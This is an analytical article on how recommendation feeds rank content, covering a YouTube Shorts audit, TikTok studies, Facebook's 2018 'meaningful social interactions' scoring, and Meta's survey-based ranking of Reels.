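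The company has also given investors a different account of the cause. On an earnings call in October 2025, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, credited the recommendation systems with "driving robust watch time growth" in Shorts and on televisions, which he called key areas for making money. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the same call that Shorts now earned more per hour watched in the United States than traditional YouTube videos. That gives YouTube a financial reason to favour Shorts, apart from what viewers want, though it doesn't prove that the company acted on it.

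More Shorts need not mean more entertainment, since lessons and comedy can both be short or long. YouTube has not published the figures needed to tell whether any of its objectives changed the balance, which are the shares of viewing that went to comedy, music, news and education before and after each switch. It does have labels it could use. Wu and colleagues list a video's topic among the inputs to their ranking model, and the people who assess authority record each video's main subject. Without the company's data, researchers have to follow recommendations from outside and label the topics themselves, as a recent audit of Shorts did.

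## YouTube Shorts: an audit of the drift from politics to entertainment

YouTube introduced Shorts in 2021, at first limiting each video to one minute, and over two billion people now watch them every month. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) sent automated browsers through the feed thousands of times to see what it recommends after a political video. They concluded that it consistently moves viewers away from politics and towards entertainment.

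The researchers found their starting videos by keyword search: 2,124 on the South China Sea, where China and several neighbours have rival claims, 281 on Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, and 2,137 on general topics. For each one, a browser with no history, cookies or login opened the video and swiped through the next 50 recommendations. The researchers did this three times per starting video, once watching each video for 3 seconds, once for 15 seconds, and once in full, up to a minute, for a total of 13,626 sessions. Their reported total of 685,842 videos includes repeats, so a video that appeared in 1,000 sessions counts 1,000 times.

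GPT-4o, a language model, then used the titles and transcripts to label each video as politics, entertainment or neither, assign it one of five emotional tones and rate its relevance to the starting subject.

| Starting topic | Starting videos | Recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | Mostly political, with a neutral or angry tone | Mostly entertainment from the first recommendation, and more joyful |
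| Taiwan's election | Mostly political, with a neutral tone | Mostly entertainment after the first recommendation, and more joyful |
| General | Mostly entertainment, with about 10% politics | Mostly entertainment, with almost no politics and no change in tone |

For both political subjects, relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, regardless of watch time. The recommended videos also had far more views, likes and comments than the starting videos.

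GPT-4o labelled topics correctly about 85% of the time and emotions about 67%, but Cakmak and colleagues measured this on news articles, headlines, Reddit comments and written dialogues because they had no labelled Shorts. Random errors at those rates couldn't explain the disappearance of politics from the feed. The distinction between entertainment and "neither" is less reliable, because the model had only the category names and had to classify a cooking clip or a wordless prank from its title. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) analysed still frames from the videos and also found that topics shifted. The emotion results add little, because replacing videos about a naval standoff with comedy makes a feed more cheerful whether or not YouTube favours cheerful videos.

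### A change in a single step

Nearly all of the change from politics to entertainment came between the starting video and the first few recommendations, so it was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. After that, the mix stayed roughly the same. The starting video seems to have had little effect on what followed, and the browsers probably saw what Shorts shows any viewer without a watch history. This pattern and the sudden rise in views and likes both suggest that Shorts defaults to popular videos.

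The results for watch time fit this explanation. Browsers that watched in full did not receive more videos about the South China Sea than those that left after three seconds, though they should have if YouTube had inferred an interest in the topic from longer viewing.

But the experiment gave YouTube very little information about viewing preferences. Someone who likes politics watches the political videos and swipes past the rest, whereas each of these browsers played a dance clip for as long as a report on Taiwan. After the first recommendation, the browsers were also shown hardly any political videos. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that watch time doesn't reduce the bias. It is safer to conclude only that a new viewer who watches every video for the same length of time doesn't get more politics by watching longer.

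The sessions may also have been too short. At three seconds a video, a session took under three minutes, and even the full-length sessions took less than an hour of viewing. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok's recommendations didn't reflect what users had just done. In the histories of 100 users, feeds became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos, so results from new accounts may not apply to older ones.

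Another approach is to give each account a history first. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each account searched for videos on a subject, waited a day, and then used the feed for an hour a day over 15 days. The accounts watched videos that matched their assigned interest and skipped the others after a second or two. A similar test on Shorts could show whether the feed keeps recommending political videos to an account that keeps watching them.

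Audits with automated accounts have problems of their own. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier ones. They found that watching videos now affected the feed most, whereas following a creator had done so before. That comparison is uncertain because records obtained from TikTok suggested that the platform may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. The researchers also found that changing the measure of personalisation could completely change the findings. Zaki, who worked on an audit of political videos on TikTok, told PsyPost that its bots simulated new users and that people with long histories might have different experiences (*TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*).

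### How light is the supply?

Shorts may also contain little politics because creators upload little of it. Cakmak and colleagues didn't measure what creators uploaded, but *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (Violot, Elmas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, provides a rough baseline. It covers 9.9 million Shorts and 6.9 million longer videos that about 70,000 channels uploaded in 2021 and 2022. Its counts give the following approximate shares for some of YouTube's 15 categories.

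| Category | Share of Shorts | Share of longer videos |
|---|---|---|
| People & Blogs | 43% | 21% |
| Entertainment | 18% | 21% |
| How-to & Style | 11% | 12% |
| Education | 8% | 15% |
| Comedy | 3% | 1.3% |
| News & Politics | 1.1% | 9.6% |

A feed that picked at random from these Shorts would show about one News & Politics video in every 90, or roughly one every two 50-video sessions. The audit's feeds showed almost no politics, which is therefore close to what supply alone would produce.

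This also weakens the audit's finding for general topics, where politics fell from about 10% to almost nothing. Cakmak and colleagues found the general starting videos by searching for each of YouTube's 15 categories, two of which are News & Politics and Nonprofits & Activism. That method would have produced a sizeable share of politics even if hardly anyone had uploaded any, so the 10% is a poor baseline for judging their suggestion that YouTube systematically avoids political topics.

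It is harder to say whether the feed over-supplies entertainment. The categories Entertainment, Comedy, Gaming, Music, Film & Animation, Sports, and Pets & Animals together make up about 33% of Shorts and 38% of longer videos. But People & Blogs is the default category, so it probably includes many light videos whose creators never chose a label. Adding all of it raises the shares to 76% of Shorts and 59% of longer videos. A feed with 60% entertainment could therefore be well above or well below the share among Shorts overall, depending on how much of People & Blogs counts as entertainment.

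Creators also have less reason to make news in this format. In late 2022, the average Short had 5.2 times as many views as the average longer video. The ratio was 5.7 for Entertainment but only 2.8 for News & Politics. Some serious subjects did well, though, and Nonprofits & Activism had the highest ratio of any category, at 12.9. These views depended partly on what YouTube recommended, so the ranking also affects what creators make.

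Violot and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, acknowledge that their sample leans towards their search terms, which were popular categories on TikTok. They also included only channels that had posted at least one Short, which excluded any news organisation that made only long reports. The true gap in news between Shorts and longer videos may therefore be wider.

### What real people's feeds contain

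Several recent studies of real TikTok users' feeds generally found more politics than the browsers were shown on Shorts. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed watch histories donated by 624 people. In the two months before Germany's 2025 election, 5% of the videos were political on average, and about 1% came from traditional news organisations. The political share may be lower among Germans in general. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok*, the donors were mostly well-educated women in their twenties, and about 80% of them voted for the Greens or the Left Party.

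The answer also depends heavily on who decides what is political. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 366 Americans to label at least 40 videos each in their own feeds in 2023. On average, participants considered 17% of the videos political, including police body-camera footage and news about the British royal family. Only 6% of all labels were "explicitly political". Of the 2,368 videos participants marked as political, just one came from an account on a recent list of politicians, candidates and campaigns.

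Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give entertainment's share, since the other 83% or 95% includes recipes, lessons and product reviews. *What did Americans watch on TikTok?* (Panek, 2025) comes closer to measuring it. In April 2024, Panek's team asked a representative sample of about 300 Americans for links to the last ten TikTok videos they had watched, then viewed and labelled them all. Comedy and dance together made up less than half. A video could have several labels, so a comedy sketch about relationships counted under both. The same people's YouTube viewing contained less comedy and more educational videos, such as tutorials. The method relies on people copying their links honestly, and comedy and dance are only part of entertainment, but the results show a much more varied mix of videos than the Shorts audit does.

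Surveys, as well as viewing behaviour, give some support to the claim that viewers simply want entertainment. The Pew Research Center found that 95% of American adults on TikTok use it for entertainment and 81% call this a major reason, while only about a third give politics as a reason. A separate Pew analysis found that most of the accounts they follow post about pop culture and entertainment. A mostly light feed would therefore roughly match these users' stated reasons for using TikTok, although we can't tell from those reasons what mix they would like once they are there.

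The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reprinted a *Washington Post* study of 14.8 million TikTok videos shown to nearly 900 Americans. For each video, the *Post* compared how often its topic came up in the 50 videos before it and the 50 after. Undoing the effect of watching one full video took an average of 1.3 skips for both politics and cats, and 2.2 for mental health. This gives no sign that TikTok drops politics faster than light content, though the ratio doesn't show how many extra videos on a topic each full viewing brought. TikTok called the method incomplete.

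### What a decisive audit would need

To find out whether ranking adds entertainment, researchers would have to compare the existing ranking with another one, using real users and the same supply of videos. YouTube could do this by filling a few places in each person's Shorts feed at random from the whole catalogue. If entertainment took 70% of the usual places and 50% of the random ones, the ranking would be adding entertainment. It could also be favouring politics while showing very little of it, for example if politics took 2% of the usual places and 1% of the random ones. Asking the same users what mix they wanted would give a second baseline. People would also have to watch a sample of the videos to check the labels, and the test would need repeating, given how quickly the TikTok findings went out of date.

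Outsiders can't alter the feed, but they can measure the supply of videos better than by keyword search. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, generate possible video addresses at random and record which ones exist, which gives a fair sample of everything on YouTube or TikTok. Such a sample is still an odd standard for judging a feed, because many people upload videos only for family or friends, and a YouTube video with just 150 views has more views than about two thirds of videos on the site. The category recorded for each video is the one its uploader chose, which doesn't reliably describe the content. The samples are also becoming harder to collect because YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to companies scraping its videos to train AI models.

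## Facebook in 2018: ranking for conversation instead of viral video

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed, the page of posts that users scroll through, to encourage "meaningful social interactions" instead of passive viewing. Few large companies have so openly changed a ranking objective to show people less viral video. Outsiders also know an unusual amount about what happened, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021.

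Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave well-being as the reason for the change. Fortune (2018) reported that he told product teams to switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with one another. According to The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018), he wanted less "passive content", meaning videos and articles that people simply watch or read. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

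The company had another reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause, but suspected that video and other professional content was part of it. In an internal training video, an employee cited an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and said people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook was willing to lose some viewing time in the hope of gaining comments and keeping its users.

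### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook built the first version of its new metric in just over a month. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff decided what each reaction was worth. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would go on to write. The weights were therefore partly meant to get people to post.

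| Reaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies but agree on the rest. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. In the survey, people had cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

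Facebook used these points to measure how well its ranking worked, so they weren't necessarily the weights in the value formula that scored each post. But Facebook wanted the feed to produce as many points as possible, so it tried to predict which posts would start conversations and moved them up. The points and the weights matched for emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the ranking algorithm had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017.

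In an invented example of how much the ranking objective matters, Facebook shows a funny video to 1,000 people and a post about closing a local school to another 1,000. The old ranking considered many reactions, but the example simplifies it to viewing time, which Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing.

| | Funny video | Contested post |
|---|---|---|
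| Likes | 60 | 15 |
| Emoji reactions | 20 | 20 |
| Reshares without text | 10 | 6 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 20 |
| Score before: average seconds viewed | 40 | 12 |
| Score after: points | 270 | 745 |

Although people spend much more time on the video, it scores far fewer points than the contested post because of the comments. Without them, the video would lead by 210 points to 145. The contested post scores higher if a significant comment is worth about four points or more, and Facebook made it worth 30.

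The new objective could also work as intended. A friend's wedding photo with 100 likes, 50 emoji reactions and ten significant comments would earn 650 points, more than twice the video's total. But a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word congratulation. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the company's research seemed quite limited, because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

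### Fifty million fewer hours

Facebook had already cut back on viral video before it announced the new objective. Facebook (2018) reported that changes it made in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. On its earnings call for that quarter, Facebook estimated the fall at 5% and attributed it to updated video recommendations and other changes to improve quality. The site had 1.4 billion daily users, so the average user spent about two minutes less on it each day, out of roughly 43.

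The figure shows that a company can reduce passive viewing by changing its ranking, and that people don't necessarily spend the saved time on other posts. The timing rules out the January change as the cause. YouTube's watch time rose when it demoted tabloid videos, so Facebook may have been removing videos that people liked more, or at least kept watching. Facebook estimated the effect itself and published few details.

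Reports conflict on how the January change affected viewing time. According to Hagey and Horwitz, company tests in August 2018 found that time on the platform had declined, while the fall in comments had slowed and daily user numbers had mostly improved. Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that recorded increases in likes, comments, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feeds during 2018. Both accounts could be right, because people also spend time on other parts of Facebook, and the two documents may cover different tests.

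None of these accounts breaks the feed down by subject, so nobody outside the company can say how far entertainment's share fell. The best available substitute is traffic to publishers' websites, which depended heavily on Facebook. Traffic in the first half of 2018 was down from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. These falls fit Facebook's promise to show fewer posts from publishers, though other causes may have contributed. They also show that the change was not aimed at entertainment in particular. Facebook was demoting passive content, which includes news reports as well as comedy sketches.

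### What people comment on

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed article titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm because he had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously.

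One of the researchers found that month that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and the pattern held when the analysis added 13 other popular publishers and sites. A publisher could therefore gain from provoking people, although the negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since an inflammatory subject could attract both. The researcher compared Facebook's incentives to feeding users fast food, which sells well until people notice what it does to them.

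Staff at one Polish party estimated that the ranking change had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks brought the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. The estimates are the parties' own, and politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Still, the models of competing creators would predict this behaviour when a low-effort tactic gets as much engagement as a good post.

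Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion but is weaker. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics increased by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Such a dispute would have made people angrier under any ranking.

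The strongest evidence that the ranking formula itself did harm comes from tests that changed it. The formula included an element called "downstream MSI" (for meaningful social interactions), which promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this element for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content. This shows that Facebook's choice of weights affected which posts spread, regardless of what people were already inclined to say. The result concerns false content rather than angry content, but researchers later tested the effect of ranking on hostile content more directly on X, Facebook and Instagram.

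Many users also said in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. According to one internal memo, people found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, so part of the original idea was sound. But Facebook's researchers concluded that the harm from the weight given to comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

### Facebook's reply and the new weights

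Facebook denied that it had knowingly made people angry. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some of them had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric was no "sea change", because the ranking had always considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions first. Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper had quoted selectively and that some proposed fixes had drawbacks worse than the problem, but did not discuss the weights.

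The objection about drawbacks is fair in principle, since reducing the weight of reshares would also slow down useful posts. But Facebook was partly worried about its own metric, MSI. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the downstream change beyond politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve well-being, but was now willing to reject a change with the same aim in order to protect the metric.

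Facebook did revise the formula in several steps:

- In 2019 it added survey answers about which posts people found worth their time, as Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains.
- In spring 2020 it reduced the downstream element for posts about politics and health.
- During 2020 it cut the "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5 and then announced that it would count for nothing. It also planned to ignore deleted comments and comments of a single character.
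- In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Removing points for anger may have made little difference to a post that people argued about. If all 20 emoji reactions to the school post were angry, setting their value to zero would lower its score from 745 to 645, still far above the video's 270, because its comments earn 600. Reducing the weight on political comments, as Facebook began to do in 2021, addresses the problem more directly, but it doesn't change the scores of arguments about celebrities or parenting.

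The problem was that Facebook had replaced one kind of engagement with another. Like watch time, the number of comments is a poor guide to what people value, because it doesn't distinguish a conversation from a quarrel. The 2018 change shows that a company can move a feed away from viral entertainment, but it gives no reason to expect that the replacement will be more informative or more welcome to users.

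### The return to recommended video

Facebook began adding video back within months. In April 2018 staff found that relying on the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android app users in India, and suggested recommending more videos to make up the loss. By the end of September Facebook was mixing the two approaches in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that the metric no longer helped increase visits, and that ranking public content worked better.

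TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, gave the company a stronger reason to change course. The company, now called Meta, copied TikTok's format by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By October 2022 Zuckerberg wanted to build a "discovery engine" that would find the best videos, photos and text for each person, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022). That year he also promised to double the amount of recommended content, according to Vice's *Zuckerberg Promises to Double Amount of Content You Didn't Ask For*.

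The antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia shows how far Americans' use of both apps had shifted by January 2025.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in share of time spent on Reels over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |
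| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

Friends' content must therefore have taken up about 22% of Facebook time at the start of 2023. These figures show that Meta has abandoned its 2018 aim of a feed built around friends, but they are grouped by who posted the content rather than by subject, so they don't measure how much of it was entertainment.

Reels was extremely successful at raising engagement. When Meta withheld it from a control group on Instagram, users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A test on Facebook had similar results. The lower rate of quitting suggests that many users got something they valued. Recommendations have kept improving since, and Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg credited them with a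 5% increase in time spent on Facebook in a single quarter, the same percentage the company had given up at the end of 2017.

The court thought Meta would struggle to go back to showing mostly friends' posts, because people now post less in public and send more to friends privately. Instagram staff reported in an internal presentation that the app was running out of friends' posts to show, and they considered the ranking an unlikely cause. But ranking may have contributed over a longer period. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranked feeds encourage people to add friends they hardly know, since they will rarely see those people's dull posts, and that this discourages personal sharing. Some colleagues disagreed. If the employee was right, the feed helped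 reduce the supply of the posts Facebook was trying to promote.

Users have told Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but the court gave more weight to an experiment in which Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less. Time spent hardly changed in either group. This is good evidence that a few more friends' posts wouldn't keep people on the site longer, but time spent is a poor measure of whether people want them, because the news that a friend has had a baby takes five seconds to read. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company has since looked for a better guide to what people value within Reels, by surveying viewers and training its ranking on their answers.

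## Facebook Reels: ranking by what viewers say in surveys

Facebook has used survey answers to rank posts for years, but the fullest public account of how these surveys affect a feed is from January 2026 and covers Reels. Meta had found that ranking by likes and watch time favoured videos with brief appeal over ones that matched people's lasting interests. To correct this, it uses a model trained on a few thousand survey answers a day.

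### How a few thousand answers affect the whole feed

Each day, Facebook asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions a single question: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers can answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Random selection gives a fairer sample than likes do, because a small share of users often accounts for most engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 review of industry practice by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues.

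The people who answer may still differ from those who don't, so Meta gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Suppose a feed has equal numbers of regular and occasional users, but regular users give 80 of every 100 answers. If half of the regular users who answer and a fifth of the occasional ones say that a video matched their interests, 44% of all answers are positive. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the figure to 35%. The weighting corrects only for differences that Meta records, so it doesn't help if, among people of the same age and habits, the contented ones answer more often.

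Meta then trains a small model to predict the answers. A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a model from scratch on millions of videos, but Meta already has a large model that predicts reactions such as likes, shares and watch time. The small model takes those predictions as inputs, along with some data about the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations go with a high rating. It might learn, for instance, that people who are likely to finish a video say it matched their interests more often when they are also likely to follow its creator.

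The result is an estimate of how likely a particular viewer is to rate a particular video highly. Meta adds this estimate to the value formula, which gives some videos a modest boost and demotes others. Meta also uses the estimates earlier, when gathering candidates, to revise its list of each user's interests and to train the gathering models. This may matter more than the boost, because only candidates can be boosted. *USM* (2024) describes a similar use of surveys at TikTok, though the aim there is to spot videos that give viewers a bad experience.

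Ranking by a survey model still depends heavily on predicted engagement, because the model predicts survey answers largely from predicted behaviour. If two people are likely to react in the same way, it will usually predict the same answer for both, even if one will be glad to have seen the video and the other sorry. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms had found that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics. Weak predictions can still change the overall mix of a feed, as weak predictions of clicks do.

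### Results on Reels

Meta compared the survey model with the rules it had previously used to infer people's interests. When the old rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. This figure is their precision, and the survey model's was 63.2%. Meta also reports accuracy, the share of all videos sorted correctly, and recall, the share of matching videos that each method found. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches, so the results for every 1,000 videos would look roughly like this:

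| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The old rules had a precision of 48.3%, only a little better than the 39% that picking videos at random would have given. Assuming that no video matched anyone's interests would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The survey model is a clear improvement, though more than a third of its picks are still wrong. Social Media Today reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this compares the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy.

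Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, and total engagement rose 5.2%. Breaches of Meta's content standards fell 0.34%. People also saw more niche, high-quality videos and fewer generic popular ones, although Meta gives no figures for this.

Ratings would probably have risen in any case, because Meta seems to have measured success with the same question it had trained the model to predict. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests, like the rise in watch time when YouTube demoted tabloid videos, that the old ranking wasn't getting as much engagement as it could. The popularity default is the likely explanation, as with Netflix's updates. But Meta's post doesn't define total engagement or give margins of error, and a 5.2% rise is very large for a change to a mature feed.

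As at Netflix, niche content can still be entertainment. Most people count things that amuse them among their interests, so the survey question does little to reduce entertainment. Meta also interprets "interests" broadly, to include a video's music, production style and mood as well as its subject.

### Three questions that favour different videos

People can find a video interesting without thinking it a good use of their time, so the wording of a survey question affects which videos rank highly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions on a large video feed. All eight work at Meta, though they don't name the platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, users in 18 countries answered one of the questions just after a video appeared in their feed, whether they had watched or skipped it.

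The researchers then tried to predict who would come back to watch videos the next day. They used 28 days of each person's activity and other data, first without any survey answer and then with one.

| Question | Answers collected | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How well did the video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
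| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more like it? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only answers to the question about returning clearly helped to predict who would return. Answers about interests, the ones used on Reels, didn't help significantly, yet Meta reports that ranking by them increased retention. Both results could be right, because answers that don't help to predict who will return may still help to identify videos that make viewers slightly more likely to return.

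On average, viewers' answers about whether they intended to return had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether a video was worth the time and 0.58 with their answers about interests. For videos about learning, motivation and DIY, the intention to return was more closely related to worth (0.69) than to interest (0.55), but for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was more closely related to interest (0.65) than to worth (0.51).

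People therefore seem to return to celebrity videos mainly because the subject interests them, and to lessons mainly because they found the last one worth their time. Suppose 70% of viewers say a celebrity clip matches their interests and 35% say it was worth their time, while for a lesson on fixing a tap the figures are 40% and 75%. The clip would rank above the lesson in a feed ordered by interest, but below it in one ordered by worth. These figures are invented, because Bakhshi and colleagues don't report average answers by subject. Their correlations suggest that the choice of question would affect the balance between entertainment and education, but they don't show by how much.

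Viewers answer the question about returning by predicting their behaviour rather than stating a preference. For someone who watches Reels in bed every night and regrets it every morning, an honest answer would be "very likely". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self would partly explain that answer. This is probably the most useful of the three questions to the company, but it is the furthest from asking what people would choose on reflection.

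The question may also predict well for reasons that have little to do with the video. Someone who is about to go on holiday or has decided to give up the app will say they are unlikely to return, no matter what they have just watched. A live ranking system can't use this information, because it has to predict the answer from past behaviour before showing the video. The gain from 78% to 83% therefore doesn't show how much a model that predicts the answers will help.

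### From an answer to a boost

To change the ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a viewer would say they were likely to return, leaving out neutral answers. If the predicted chance is above 0.76, the video's score goes up by a fixed amount. If it is below 0.38, the score goes down, and by more the lower the chance is. Between these limits, the score doesn't change. The researchers chose the limits so that about 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions would match what viewers would have said.

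With invented scores, a boost of 0.05 and a demotion equal to half the distance below 0.38, three videos might change places like this:

| | Original score | Predicted chance of a positive answer | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 1.05 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lesson | 0.98 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 1.03 |

The lesson moves from last place to first. But if the comedy also had a predicted chance of 0.80, it would get the same boost and stay ahead of the lesson. The rule doesn't depend on genre, and it can correct only for videos that people engage with but don't expect to want more of.

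In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and the rate of likes by 0.17%, while the rate of skipping fell by 0.19%. Complaints fell by more. Reported content was down 1.4%, other negative feedback 1.5% and "not interested" responses 2.6%. (The paper describes these as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages are more plausible, because people probably report far fewer than one post in a hundred.)

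The effect on retention is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day does so 140 times in a fortnight, so a 0.03% increase amounts to one extra session among 24 such people. The margin of error is almost as large as the effect. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither next-day predictions nor a two-week test can establish longer-term value. The data included each video's topic, but the researchers don't report whether the mix of topics changed.

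### What other platforms have reported

Cunningham and colleagues based their 2024 review on a one-day workshop about signals other than engagement. The 18 participants included staff from seven platforms, five of which were already using survey predictions. They discussed what their companies had learned in private, and the team then listed whatever public evidence they could find for each claim.

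There is reasonable public evidence that ranking partly by quality can increase retention in the long run, even if engagement falls at first. Quality here means a score that is the same for every viewer, such as a rating of how much a post resembles clickbait. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it later recovered and rose above the comparison group's.

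According to the review, a test before a launch usually lasts one or two weeks, so most companies would have stopped watching long before two years. Ravi Iyer, one of the reviewers and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current figures will be good in two years.

The evidence on surveys was weaker. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other survey models didn't, depending on the wording and how the platform measured retention. The review's abstract says fairly confidently that surveys can increase retention, but its section on surveys says the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence. Meta later published some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't show what happens over months or years.

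In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But participants considered "worth your time" a low bar, and some found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube's survey once offered mostly favourable answers, up to "absolutely outstanding", to separate good videos from very good ones.

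Higher ratings for individual videos also don't necessarily make people happier with their lives, or even with the app. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. Platforms agreed that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to measure reliably.

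### The results that companies publish

Meta reports that every use of its survey model deployed on Reels has increased retention. This is limited evidence that satisfying viewers also retains them, because a company is unlikely to deploy changes that drive users away. Suppose a company tests 20 changes, all of which make people happier with what they see. Five increase retention, ten have no effect on it and five reduce it. If the company launches and publishes only the first five, outsiders will see only cases in which satisfaction and retention rose together.

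Such conflicts do occur. In 2020, for example, Zuckerberg would not launch a change if it would materially reduce Facebook's main engagement metric. Outsiders know about this only because Haugen disclosed the documents.

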